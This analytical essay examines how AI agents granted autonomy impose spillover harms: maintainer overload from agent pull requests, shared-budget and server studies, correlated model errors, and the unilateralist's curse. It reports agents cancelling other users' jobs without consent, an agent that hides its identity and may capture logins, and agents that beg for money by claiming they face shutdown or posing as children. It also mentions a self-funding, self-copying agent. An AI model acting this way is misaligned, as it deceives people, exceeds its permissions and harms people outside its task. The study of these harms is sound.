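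Amazon then relied on its contract with customers. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, with a message that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). So a customer's permission is probably enough to protect Perplexity, which makes Comet, from liability under the anti-hacking laws, but it does not oblige Amazon to let her agent in.

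Treating the agent as the customer's tool could also expose her to more legal liability. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the customers themselves. If the customer is the one who enters the site, she can less easily blame someone else for what happened there. Goldman adds that a provider that helps its users enough might still become the responsible party, but nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

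The power to refuse an agent doesn't depend on how much harm it would do. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details, which would put those customers at risk, though Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is largely a commercial concern. The tenant stands to lose much more from a single email, but he can't stop the landlord's agent from writing to his employer.

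### The same choice under different rules

Suppose a user values her agent's autonomy at $50, and the agent has a 1% chance of making an error that would cost her $2,000 and other people $8,000. The total expected harm is $100. How much of it she bears depends on the law and on how easily people can find her. The percentages below are illustrative and assume that she can pay and that money makes up for the harm.

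| Situation | Chance of tracing | Chance of a successful claim | Expected payment per error | Spillover share after payment | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous accounts, claimant must prove fault | 5% | 40% | $160 | 78% | $21.60 |
| The earlier example | 50% | 40% | $1,600 | 64% | $36 |
| User known, claimant must prove fault | 100% | 40% | $3,200 | 48% | $52 |
| User known, must pay even without fault | 100% | 95% | $7,600 | 4% | $96 |

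A selfish user would grant autonomy in the first two situations and refuse in the others, although the agent and the risk are the same in all four. Her decision is nearly private in the last situation, in that she bears almost all the expected cost, whereas most of it falls on other people in the first. She could move from the third situation to the first by giving her agent anonymous accounts, without making it any less dangerous to others.

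## Four ways in which many users' choices combine

Usually, more than one user's agent could harm a given group of people. How much one user's caution protects that group, if at all, can depend on what the other users do.

Economists have studied similar questions about protecting shared things. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defences as an example. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work makes the city safer (*total effort*). If attackers get in at the wall's lowest point, the builder who does least determines how safe everyone is (*weakest link*). If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the builder who does most determines it (*best shot*). Jack Hirshleifer had compared the three cases in a 1983 paper on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them.

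Harm from AI agents can combine in similar ways, as an accumulating load, a weakest-link outcome or a one-suffices outcome. It can also fall on separate people who have nothing shared at risk. Agents affect other people in all four patterns, but only a one-suffices outcome can involve the unilateralist's curse.

### Separate harms

Suppose 1,000 people let their agents send email without approval, and each serious error costs a different person $10,000. Of these users, 990 are careful and have a 0.1% chance of such an error in a year. The other ten are careless and have a 10% chance. The expected harm to others is

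Careful users: 990 × 0.1% × $10,000 = $9,900

Careless users: 10 × 10% × $10,000 = $10,000

The careless 1% therefore cause about half the expected harm, but the other users' choices also affect the total. If all ten careless users became as careful as the rest, the total would fall from $19,900 to $10,000. If the 990 careful users halved their risk instead, the total would fall by $4,950. Each of them would reduce the expected harm to other people by $5, however careless the remaining users were.

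The average risk across users matters most here, because multiplying it by the number of users gives the expected number of errors. The average can be very different from the typical user's risk. In this example it is about 0.2%, twice the typical user's risk, so a study that looked only at typical users would miss half the expected errors.

The chance that at least one of the 1,000 agents makes a serious error is about 87%. Each error adds its own harm, unlike in the unilateralist's curse, where a mistake is also nearly certain but the first one decides the outcome for everyone. If one agent libels a stranger and another leaks someone else's medical records, the second error does a further $10,000 of harm. A user can therefore weigh the harm her own agent might do without knowing anything about the other 999.

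### Accumulating load

Many agents can also each add a little to a burden on the same people. Suppose volunteers on a software project can review 40 proposed changes a week, and 100 people have agents that each send one every two weeks. The volunteers receive 50 a week, so the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 260 after six months. If one user stopped their agent from sending changes at the start, the backlog would reach 247 instead, and if 20 users did, there would be no backlog.

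The most important factor is how the total review work compares with what the volunteers can handle. While they have time to spare, an extra change that needs an hour of review just takes an hour of their time. Once there is a permanent queue, it also delays every later change by an hour of the volunteers' working time. At 50 arrivals a week, that affects 1,300 changes over the next six months. The sender may notice only that her own change is taking a long time.

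Something like this happened to open-source software projects in 2026. Contributors propose changes by sending *pull requests*, which a maintainer reviews and then accepts or rejects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. The number of these sent each month rose from 62 in January to 342 in May and stayed near that level through July.

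Over the whole study, which went back to 2024, 1,074 people sent 1,786 such requests. The median sender sent one and the most prolific sent 52, so 97% of the requests would have remained without that person. At Click, a library for building command-line programs, 256 people sent 291.

These figures count the requests that maintainers marked, which may differ from those that AI agents sent. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any marked requests, and others may have dealt with the problem without using the term. Some of the increase may have come from maintainers adopting the term. Some senders may not have let an agent act alone, since a person can read a model's code and still submit something poor.

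*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers named burnout as their main worry. A large project has more reviewers, but it evidently attracts more than enough extra submissions to occupy them.

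Apache DataFusion, a tool for querying large datasets, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to its maintainer (Lamb, 2026, *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*). The number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. Some contributors were far from typical, such as one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

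Lamb thinks most of the people involved mean well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may sincerely want to help. But good intentions don't make the backlog a case of the unilateralist's curse, because no single sender can create it for everyone.

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons. In the classic example, each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture, but overgrazing harms them all. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time. An agent can write a change in minutes, but as long as a person has to check any part of each change, total review time grows with the number of changes.

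Varian's analysis of total effort explains why individual restraint is unlikely to be enough. Suppose a user could save 100 people, including herself, a minute each by spending an hour checking her agent's work. The group would gain 100 minutes for 60 minutes' work, but she would gain only one minute. In Varian's model, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost makes all the effort, and everyone else relies on that person. Adding more people with the same costs and benefits doesn't increase the total effort, although the amount that would be best for the group keeps rising.

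DataFusion shifted one of these burdens to contributors. It had tested every proposed change on shared computers, and in the autumn some tests waited more than seven hours to start. The project moved the tests to the contributors' own computing allowances, which cut the wait to minutes. It could not shift the demand on maintainers' attention in the same way, so it limited each outside contributor to three open pull requests. GitHub, which hosts the project, had promoted such limits in June in Moraes and Wolf (2026), *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

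A per-person limit on pull requests helps when one person sends twelve in an evening, but it does little when hundreds of people send one each. At Click, even a limit of one per person would have stopped at most 35 of the 291 marked requests. On 1 December, Lamb reported that the number of open pull requests at DataFusion was still climbing.

Flue and tldraw have gone further and refuse all pull requests from outsiders, according to MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*. A careful newcomer can't contribute code to either project because of what many other people sent. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also found that, from 2025, 294 widely used projects accepted pull requests from one-time contributors at a rate 18% below what earlier trends predicted. The comparison doesn't show whether maintainers became stricter or submissions got worse, and other changes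 in 2025 may have contributed to the shortfall.

Better agents don't necessarily reduce maintainers' work. The maintainers of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, ended their rewards for reporting security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of reports about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October the reports were typically accurate, which he felt made them impossible to ignore. In the *Daniel's week* newsletter of 24 October, he wrote that about ten a day had been arriving.

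Stenberg (2026) estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes between hours and days to assess. At four hours each, ten reports a day would create 40 hours of work every day. Assessing reports also helps curl's users, who are safer when vulnerabilities are fixed, and the team had thirteen confirmed ones awaiting publication that week. But the key maintainers were all overloaded, Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. From 26 October the project asked people to report less serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help assess them. It also reduced the number of open pull requests allowed per contributor to two, whether or not they used AI.

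Baltes and colleagues favour rules like these, which the people sharing the resource make and enforce themselves. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that managed shared resources without ruining them.

### Weakest link

Suppose 50 people's agents have access to the same office network, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of letting in an intruder, who could then reach everyone. If these risks are independent, the chance that all 50 agents stay secure for a year is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that an intruder gets in is about 39%.

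| Risk from each of 49 users | Risk from the remaining user | Risk to the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% |
| 1% | 20% | 51% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 37% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

The least careful user matters most in this pattern. If she reduced her risk from 20% to 1%, the network's risk would fall by almost 12 percentage points. If a careful user eliminated her own 1% risk, the network's risk would fall by only half a point. But the careful users matter as a group, because halving all their risks would help slightly more than the careless user's reduction.

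This is a looser version of Varian's weakest link, since in his version only the weakest defence counts. His version fits better when an intruder looks for the easiest way in. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a campaign early that year in which the attacker moved on to easier targets after meeting stronger defences. It also cites warnings that agents with trusted access could help an intruder reach the rest of an organisation's network, and that many people install OpenClaw without isolating it first.

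Adding users makes a weakest-link system less safe. If each of 100 people independently had a 1% chance of causing a failure, the risk to the network would be 63%. Varian reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that some people find precautions more burdensome than others. A larger group is likely to include someone who finds them especially burdensome, and in his model that person sets the level of protection because nobody else gains by doing more.

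Even so, Hirshleifer thought people would shirk less here than in the other cases, because nobody can leave her part to someone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported this with laboratory experiments, in which free riding was lowest under weakest-link rules and highest under best-shot rules. But a person has good reason to do her part only if she expects the others to do theirs. Hirshleifer's analysis allowed for a range of stable outcomes, from no effort by anyone to fairly high effort by everyone.

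*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines how a group can get stuck with nobody taking precautions. In its example, two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in, and neither has time to screen bags that transfer from the other. The paper assumes a 20% chance (p) that an airline's own unscreened bags destroy one of its planes, a 10% chance (q) that the other airline's unscreened bags do so, a loss (L) of 1,000 and a screening cost (c) of 185. These risks are unrealistically high, but they make the arithmetic easy.

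| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to an airline that screens | 185 | 285 |
| Expected cost to an airline that does not | 200 | 280 |

An airline does better to screen if the other one screens, and better not to if the other one doesn't. Both choices are therefore stable once both airlines have made them, though screening costs each of them 185 and not screening costs 280. Screening is worth less next to a careless partner because a plane can be lost only once. One time in ten, the partner's bag would destroy it anyway, so the benefit of screening falls from pL, or 200, to pL(1 − q), or 180. The airlines can get stuck whenever the cost lies between those two figures:

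pL(1 − q) < c < pL

A computer network makes the problem worse, because an infected machine can infect every other machine, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If there are n machines and the others are all unprotected, protecting one's own is worth

pL(1 − q)^(n − 1)

With the same numbers and 50 machines, the benefit is about 1.15, compared with 200 for a machine on its own. Kunreuther and Heal proved that the benefit approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. An employee in a careless office may therefore be right that restricting her agent would hardly protect her, although everyone would be better off if they all restricted their agents.

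A binding rule can help in such a group without making anyone worse off, since each airline saves 95 when both have to screen. Sometimes persuading a few participants is enough. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), a follow-up that allows for differences between participants, gives conditions under which a change by some leads the rest to follow.

Making one user pay for the damage regardless of fault can work badly here. The network is secure only if every agent is, and if the other users expected full compensation, they would have no reason to secure their own agents. Varian shows that a negligence rule can solve this, because each user then has a reason to meet the standard of care when the others do.

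This differs from the unilateralist's curse because a user whose agent lets in an intruder hasn't concluded that the intrusion would be good for everyone. She may have been pessimistic about the risk and still misconfigured something.

### One suffices

Suppose 30 members of a prize committee know the winner's name a month before the announcement. Each has an agent that can read the committee's notes and post online. As with the colleagues' confidential draft, a single post by any of the agents is enough to make the secret public.

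The name could also come out by accident. If each agent has a 1% chance of including it in a post, the chance that at least one does is 26%. The calculation is the same as for the office network, and the least careful member again matters most. No one on the committee wanted the name published, so this is a one-suffices outcome without the unilateralist's curse.

The name could also come out because a member thinks it should. The winner might be a small clinic that could raise money sooner if people knew about the prize, but an early announcement would do more harm than good overall because it would damage trust in the committee. Suppose each member independently considers what would be best for everyone, and has a 15.9% chance of wrongly deciding to publish and telling her agent to post the name. There is then a 99.4% chance that at least one member does so. This has the structure of the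 curse, so the outcome depends most on the member who most favours publishing, however careful she is with her agent's settings.

The two situations call for different precautions. Requiring approval for every post would prevent most of the accidents, but a member who thought publication was right would approve the post. A meeting at which members compared their reasons could change her mind, but it would not reduce the 26% risk of an accident. Letting an agent post freely also differs from deciding to publish the name, because a member may allow it just to save time, without considering whether the name should be published.

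One user's action can also produce a good outcome for everyone. If any of 30 users can find and report a flaw in shared software, one good report is enough. This is Varian's best-shot case, and it tends to produce too little effort. In his model, the person with the most to gain relative to how hard the work is for her does all of it, but she stops too early because she ignores what the others gain.

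Varian's model predicts too little action because it assumes that acting takes effort and that everyone knows what success is worth. The curse predicts too much because it assumes that acting is easy and that people misjudge its value. An AI agent reduces the effort, so people may go from doing too little of something to doing too much of it.

Searching for flaws in curl once took so much work that the project paid people to do it. Now people send in more reports than its maintainers can comfortably handle, and some use the same tools and find the same flaws. Baltes and colleagues cite a similar problem on the Linux kernel's security list. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate reports. If ten users' agents report the same flaw, the project can fix it after the first report, but its maintainers still have to read the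 other nine.

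## When different users' agents share a system or a model

The result of one user's decision to grant an agent autonomy can depend on other users' agents, either because the agents rely on the same people or resources or because they work alike. Agents that share a budget, a calendar or a server compete for it, so an agent that does well alone may do badly, or do harm, among fifteen others. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time. Both causes can also operate together, as when ten agents that work alike send the same bug report to the same few Linux maintainers.

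### Separate agents on one budget

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared having one agent act for several people with competing requests to giving each person a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models.

In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers left jobs running overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units in which providers measure a model's output. The budget could not cover all the jobs. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Nadia needed her results for an executive review on Monday, while Rosa, whose job would have used 90 million tokens, told her agent that Friday was fine. All the jobs started automatically, so an agent had to stop or delay some before the tokens ran out.

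Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value that reflected its urgency. They scored each group by the value of the jobs it finished, as a percentage of the best possible total.

| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could communicate | Separate agents that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The ability to send messages helped a great deal, but the separate agents still achieved less than half of what a single agent did. Many never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Low scores were also associated with late starts and, above all, with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

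Other agents were too ready to act. The software let any agent cancel any job, whoever owned it. OpenAI's and Qwen's models stopped other users' jobs without agreement or warning between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. (Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human ones.)

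Agents usually finished more valuable work in runs with this kind of interference than in runs of the same scenario without it. A researcher could therefore lose a job to a colleague's agent even as the group got more valuable work done. Her own settings could not prevent this, because they limited only her own agent.

Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude groups' scores at every group size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Groups of four and eight even outscored the single agent when the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value. But every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, whereas the single agent's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone." Some of the improvement may have come from the clearer instructions rather than from having a lead.

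In a second setting, four programmers' agents had to get changes tested and merged before a release deadline. Separate agents achieved about 80% of the best possible value, compared with just over 90% for a single agent. The separate agents reached about 97% once they had a lead and knew the release manager's priorities and which change to drop.

### Urgent patients and group orders

The third setting was a fully booked clinic. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment and rebook that person. A run counted as a success for a patient only if both happened. In half of the 24 scenarios, each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts arrived over two to five calls.

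| Model | Facts in one call: one agent | Facts in one call: separate agents | Facts over several calls: one agent | Facts over several calls: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

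Missing information explains only part of the gap. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's separate agents failed a patient whose facts came in over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Often the agent booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. These agents were too reluctant to disturb other people's arrangements, while some agents on the shared budget did so too readily.

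Being able to send messages didn't always help either. In the clinic, where agents shared patient notes, the agents running Opus 5 did better without a messaging tool (81.0%) than with one (69.5%).

Instructions helped much more. Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the rate for a single agent without those instructions.

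In the last setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always sent it to whichever agent placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 46% for running them again without the block. The block was a change to the ordering platform, which no user could have made through her own agent's settings.

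*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which their goals differ. The researchers sharing the token budget faced both. There was conflict because they wanted different jobs finished, and miscoordination because none of them gained when tokens went to jobs that never finished.

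Paliskara and colleagues studied a coordination failure among agents that were already deployed, not how users decide to delegate. The users' messages were scripted, nobody chose how much autonomy to grant, and none of the arrangements had users approve each action. The results therefore can't show whether a group whose members kept approval would have done better. They do suggest that a user can't work out how useful autonomy is to her, or how it may harm others, from her own agent alone. Nadia's agent might finish her jobs if three colleagues have agents on the same budget and fail if fifteen do.

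### Nine agents and two servers

Agents can also waste a shared resource without interfering with one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), who also ran the two-road game, gave each of 16 agents one job to get processed before a deadline. Each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable.

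To isolate the effect of good news, Ezaki and colleagues scripted the earlier rounds so that nine jobs remained with one round to go. A could process six jobs and B two. Every agent received the same record of a successful request to A, and none could see what the others chose. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. But four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many to B and completed 4.88 on average.

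A user who tested such an agent by itself would have found nothing wrong, since it chose a server that was working. Yet if the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. By choosing B, it would help its own user and raise the group's total from six to seven. But if all nine agents reasoned this way, they would all choose B and complete only two jobs.

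The agents need to act differently from one another, and giving them all more information doesn't make them do so. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 how many were competing, the agents still sent every request to server A. Identical agents with identical information choose each server with the same probabilities. The best they can do is choose A about 74% of the time, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. The average is no higher because too many agents sometimes choose the same server by chance.

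Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without telling it to use the number. All nine agents had the same number in some groups and different numbers in others.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | With the same number | With different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Both versions used each number equally often, so only the grouping differed. Sol sent almost as many of the 216 requests to A when groups didn't share a number (158) as when they did (160), but each group finished about two more jobs.

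An earlier test suggests why. Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose B two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. Most of the group therefore moves to B when every member has the same high number, but the group splits between the servers when the numbers differ.

The method doesn't work for every model. Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A whatever number it was given, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that included a number. Engineers use a more dependable version of the same idea when they add random delays so that computers don't all retry a failed request at once.

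Crowding onto A also did no harm when only six jobs were waiting, or when the agents could try again in another round. The loss depends on how demand compares with capacity, as it did with the volunteers' review queue.

### Users who misjudge together

The people who deploy agents can also be alike, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. If twenty users all make the same errors, as the nations that relied on one climate model did, the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is no higher than it would be for a single user.

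Suppose twenty well-meaning users could each tell an agent to do something that would mildly harm everyone. The action's true value is −1, and each user's estimate of that value is typically off by 1. As more of the variance in their errors comes from a common source, the twenty users amount to fewer independent judges.

| Share of error variance in common | Chance that at least one of the 20 acts | Number of independent users with the same chance |
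|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8% | 20 |
| 20% | 85% | 11 |
| 50% | 65% | 6 |
| 77% | 45% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 15.9% | 1 |

Users might make the same errors because they read the same provider's guide or ask the same model whether an action is wise. Asking different models may not make their judgements much more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters.

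That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The human figures come from other research, and Spiro measures error as the forecast minus what happened, so an outcome nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. The models are also old.

People also don't necessarily adopt a model's errors. Spiro checked whether forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, and found no clear effect beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

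Shared errors reduce the expected harm only when one action is enough to cause all of it. On average, about 3.2 of the twenty users wrongly decide to act, whether their errors are independent or identical. At least one user nearly always acts if the errors are independent, while identical errors lead either all twenty to act or, more often, nobody. Identical errors are therefore much safer when the harm is the release of a secret that any one user could publish. If each mistaken user's agent would harm a different person, the average number of victims is about 3.2 either way.

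### Agents that fail together

The same arithmetic applies when the users judge well but their agents make mistakes. The prize committee's 26% risk of an accidental leak is correct only if its 30 agents make mistakes independently. If they share a model with a flaw that would make either all of them post the name or none of them, the risk is 1%, the same as for a single agent.

When agents harm different people, a shared flaw concentrates the harm in rare years without changing the expected total. Suppose 1,000 users' agents each have a 1% chance per year of doing $10,000 of harm, each to a different person. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. If the errors are independent, about ten people are harmed in a typical year, and seldom more than twenty. If a single flaw causes all the errors, nobody is harmed in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year 1,000 people lose a total of $10 million.

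Each user still imposes an expected loss of $100 on other people, so the spillover from her own decision is unchanged. If she refuses autonomy, she removes that expected loss but doesn't make the bad year less likely. The provider could prevent the bad year by fixing the flaw.

Errors needn't be perfectly correlated for this to matter. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the variance of the average error of N agents, where σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between agents:

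(1 − ρ)·σ² / N + ρ·σ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the example with 1,000 users, a correlation of only 0.1 would raise the standard deviation of yearly errors from about 3 to about 32, though the average would stay at ten.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading decisions to measure how correlated their errors were. After removing the part of each decision that responded sensibly to the price, they found that combining even an unlimited number of models would leave about half the variance of a single model. More capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

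Agreement between models can also be useful. In a simulated market, adding AI traders brought prices closer to the asset's true value. But when every trader read the same commentary with the false claim that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, prices in an all-AI market ended up five to seven times further from the true value than the baseline.

Using models from different providers only partly reduces the chance that agents will make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

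Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also found that 38 models shared more mistakes across ten sets of questions than chance would produce. This excess was about half as large for pairs whose writing had the least in common as for the most similar pairs, with similarity measured by how well a compression program could exploit patterns in both. Wrong answers to test questions are only a rough guide to mistakes with email or files, which also depend on each agent's permissions and instructions.

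Sometimes the shared fault is in the product rather than the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline that some users noticed in spring 2026 to three changes affecting Claude Code, Cowork and its toolkit for building agents. Anthropic meant one of them to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The changes did not affect people who used the models through Anthropic's API.

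Outages also affect many users at once. For 37 minutes on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed, according to Claude Status' *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). An outage usually stops an agent rather than causing it to do harm, though it can leave a task half done.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring agents, says three providers hold 80% of the market. A flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models, the report notes, though most developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps less with a subtle error than with an outage, because developers won't switch models until someone notices a problem, and an outage is much easier to notice.

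Harm that arrives all at once can also be harder to repair. PocketOS got its database back within days, but if a thousand of Railway's customers had lost theirs at once, most would probably have waited much longer. That delay would have raised the expected harm as well. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a single agent as a model risk and many agents running on one model as a risk to financial stability.

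Insurers have the same worry. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but not a failure at a provider that caused a thousand losses at once (*Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Tom's Hardware). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. It predicts that insurers will cap or exclude losses that begin with a provider.

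Shared errors can leave more of the harm uncompensated. If the 1,000 users had a joint insurance fund of $1 million, it could pay every claim in almost any year if errors were independent, but if a shared error caused all 1,000 claims in the same year, it could pay only a tenth of the $10 million claimed.

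## Testing delegation against the curse's conditions

A shared flaw can make many agents fail at once, but it doesn't let any one user decide what happens to everybody. The case for treating delegation as an instance of the unilateralist's curse depends on users having that power. It has five steps:

1. An autonomous agent can harm non-users.
2. Non-users cannot opt out.
3. Users judge the risk differently.
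4. Any one user's decision to grant autonomy fixes the outcome for everyone.
5. So the most optimistic user decides for everyone.

If letting an agent act unchecked is a shared-consequence decision, like releasing aerosols into the atmosphere, a user should be more cautious the more people face the same choice. Otherwise, she should think mainly about what her own agent might do.

### Where the argument breaks down

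Agents can clearly harm non-users, as Shambaugh's case showed, and non-users often can't opt out. Amazon can block a shopping agent, but someone whose details are in a stranger's inbox can't block the agent that reads it. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that beg people for $20, saying they will be shut down without it and sometimes pretending to be children. The recipients can refuse to pay, but nobody asked them whether they wanted the messages.

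These two steps also hold for ordinary spillovers. People who live beside a busy road can't opt out of the noise, and no single driver decides how loud it is.

Users also make different choices about agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. In the curse, the actors disagree about the value of the same thing, but users can make different choices without disagreeing about the risks. The report compares two agents that give customers financial advice, one with output filters and human oversight, and one without. Their owners might agree about every risk and still grant different amounts of autonomy because one agent is safer.

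The argument usually fails at the claim that one grant fixes the outcome for everyone. Let H(k) be the harm when k users out of N grant autonomy. The claim requires

H(1) = H(2) = … = H(N)

so that the first grant does all the harm and later ones add nothing. When agents harm separate people, H(k) grows with each grant instead.

Suppose twenty well-meaning users each have a 15.9% chance of wrongly granting autonomy. If one wrong grant is enough to cause all the harm, the harm occurs 96.8% of the time. If each wrong grant causes a twentieth of the harm, the expected harm is only 15.9% of the total, because the most optimistic user's mistake no longer decides the outcome for the other nineteen.

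The claim also fails because granting autonomy usually creates only a chance of harm, whereas a nation that releases aerosols does cool the planet. Suppose each grant independently has a chance q of causing a harm that can happen only once. After k grants, the chance that it has happened is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 90%, the first grant makes the harm 90% likely and the second raises that to 99%, so further grants hardly matter. If q is 2%, two grants make the harm about 4% likely and twelve make it 21.5% likely, so each user who refuses makes everyone noticeably safer.

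Even when a single grant of autonomy does determine the outcome, the most optimistic user decides for everyone only if the users are aiming at the common good. Otherwise the decision may fall to whoever gains most from granting autonomy or cares least about the common good. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. That resembles the curse, but an aggressive adopter may understand the risks and still want to beat a competitor.

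Information about the danger can have opposite effects in the two situations. In the curse model, the more harmful an initiative is, the less likely anyone is to undertake it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer that trusts itself more than its rival becomes more willing to go first as the expected harm from a catastrophe rises.

### Seven delegations

| What the user delegates | Who bears most of the harm from an error | Can one user fix the outcome for the others? | Type of decision |
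|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting her own files | The user | No | Her own, unless the files hold other people's information |
| Trading her own money | The user | No | Her own |
| Maintaining her employer's database | The employer and its customers | Yes, if several employees can change it | A spillover, with a possible curse among the staff |
| Writing publicly about named people | The people named | Only when several users hold the same undisclosed information | Usually a spillover |
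| Reading mail that holds a group's secret | Every member of the group | A leak does, but granting access rarely causes one | Private benefit at common risk |
| Arranging a group booking that any agent can block | The whole group | Yes, by blocking it | Sometimes the curse in reverse |
| Releasing an agent meant to fund and copy itself | Potentially anyone | Yes, if nobody can stop it | The closest fit to the curse |

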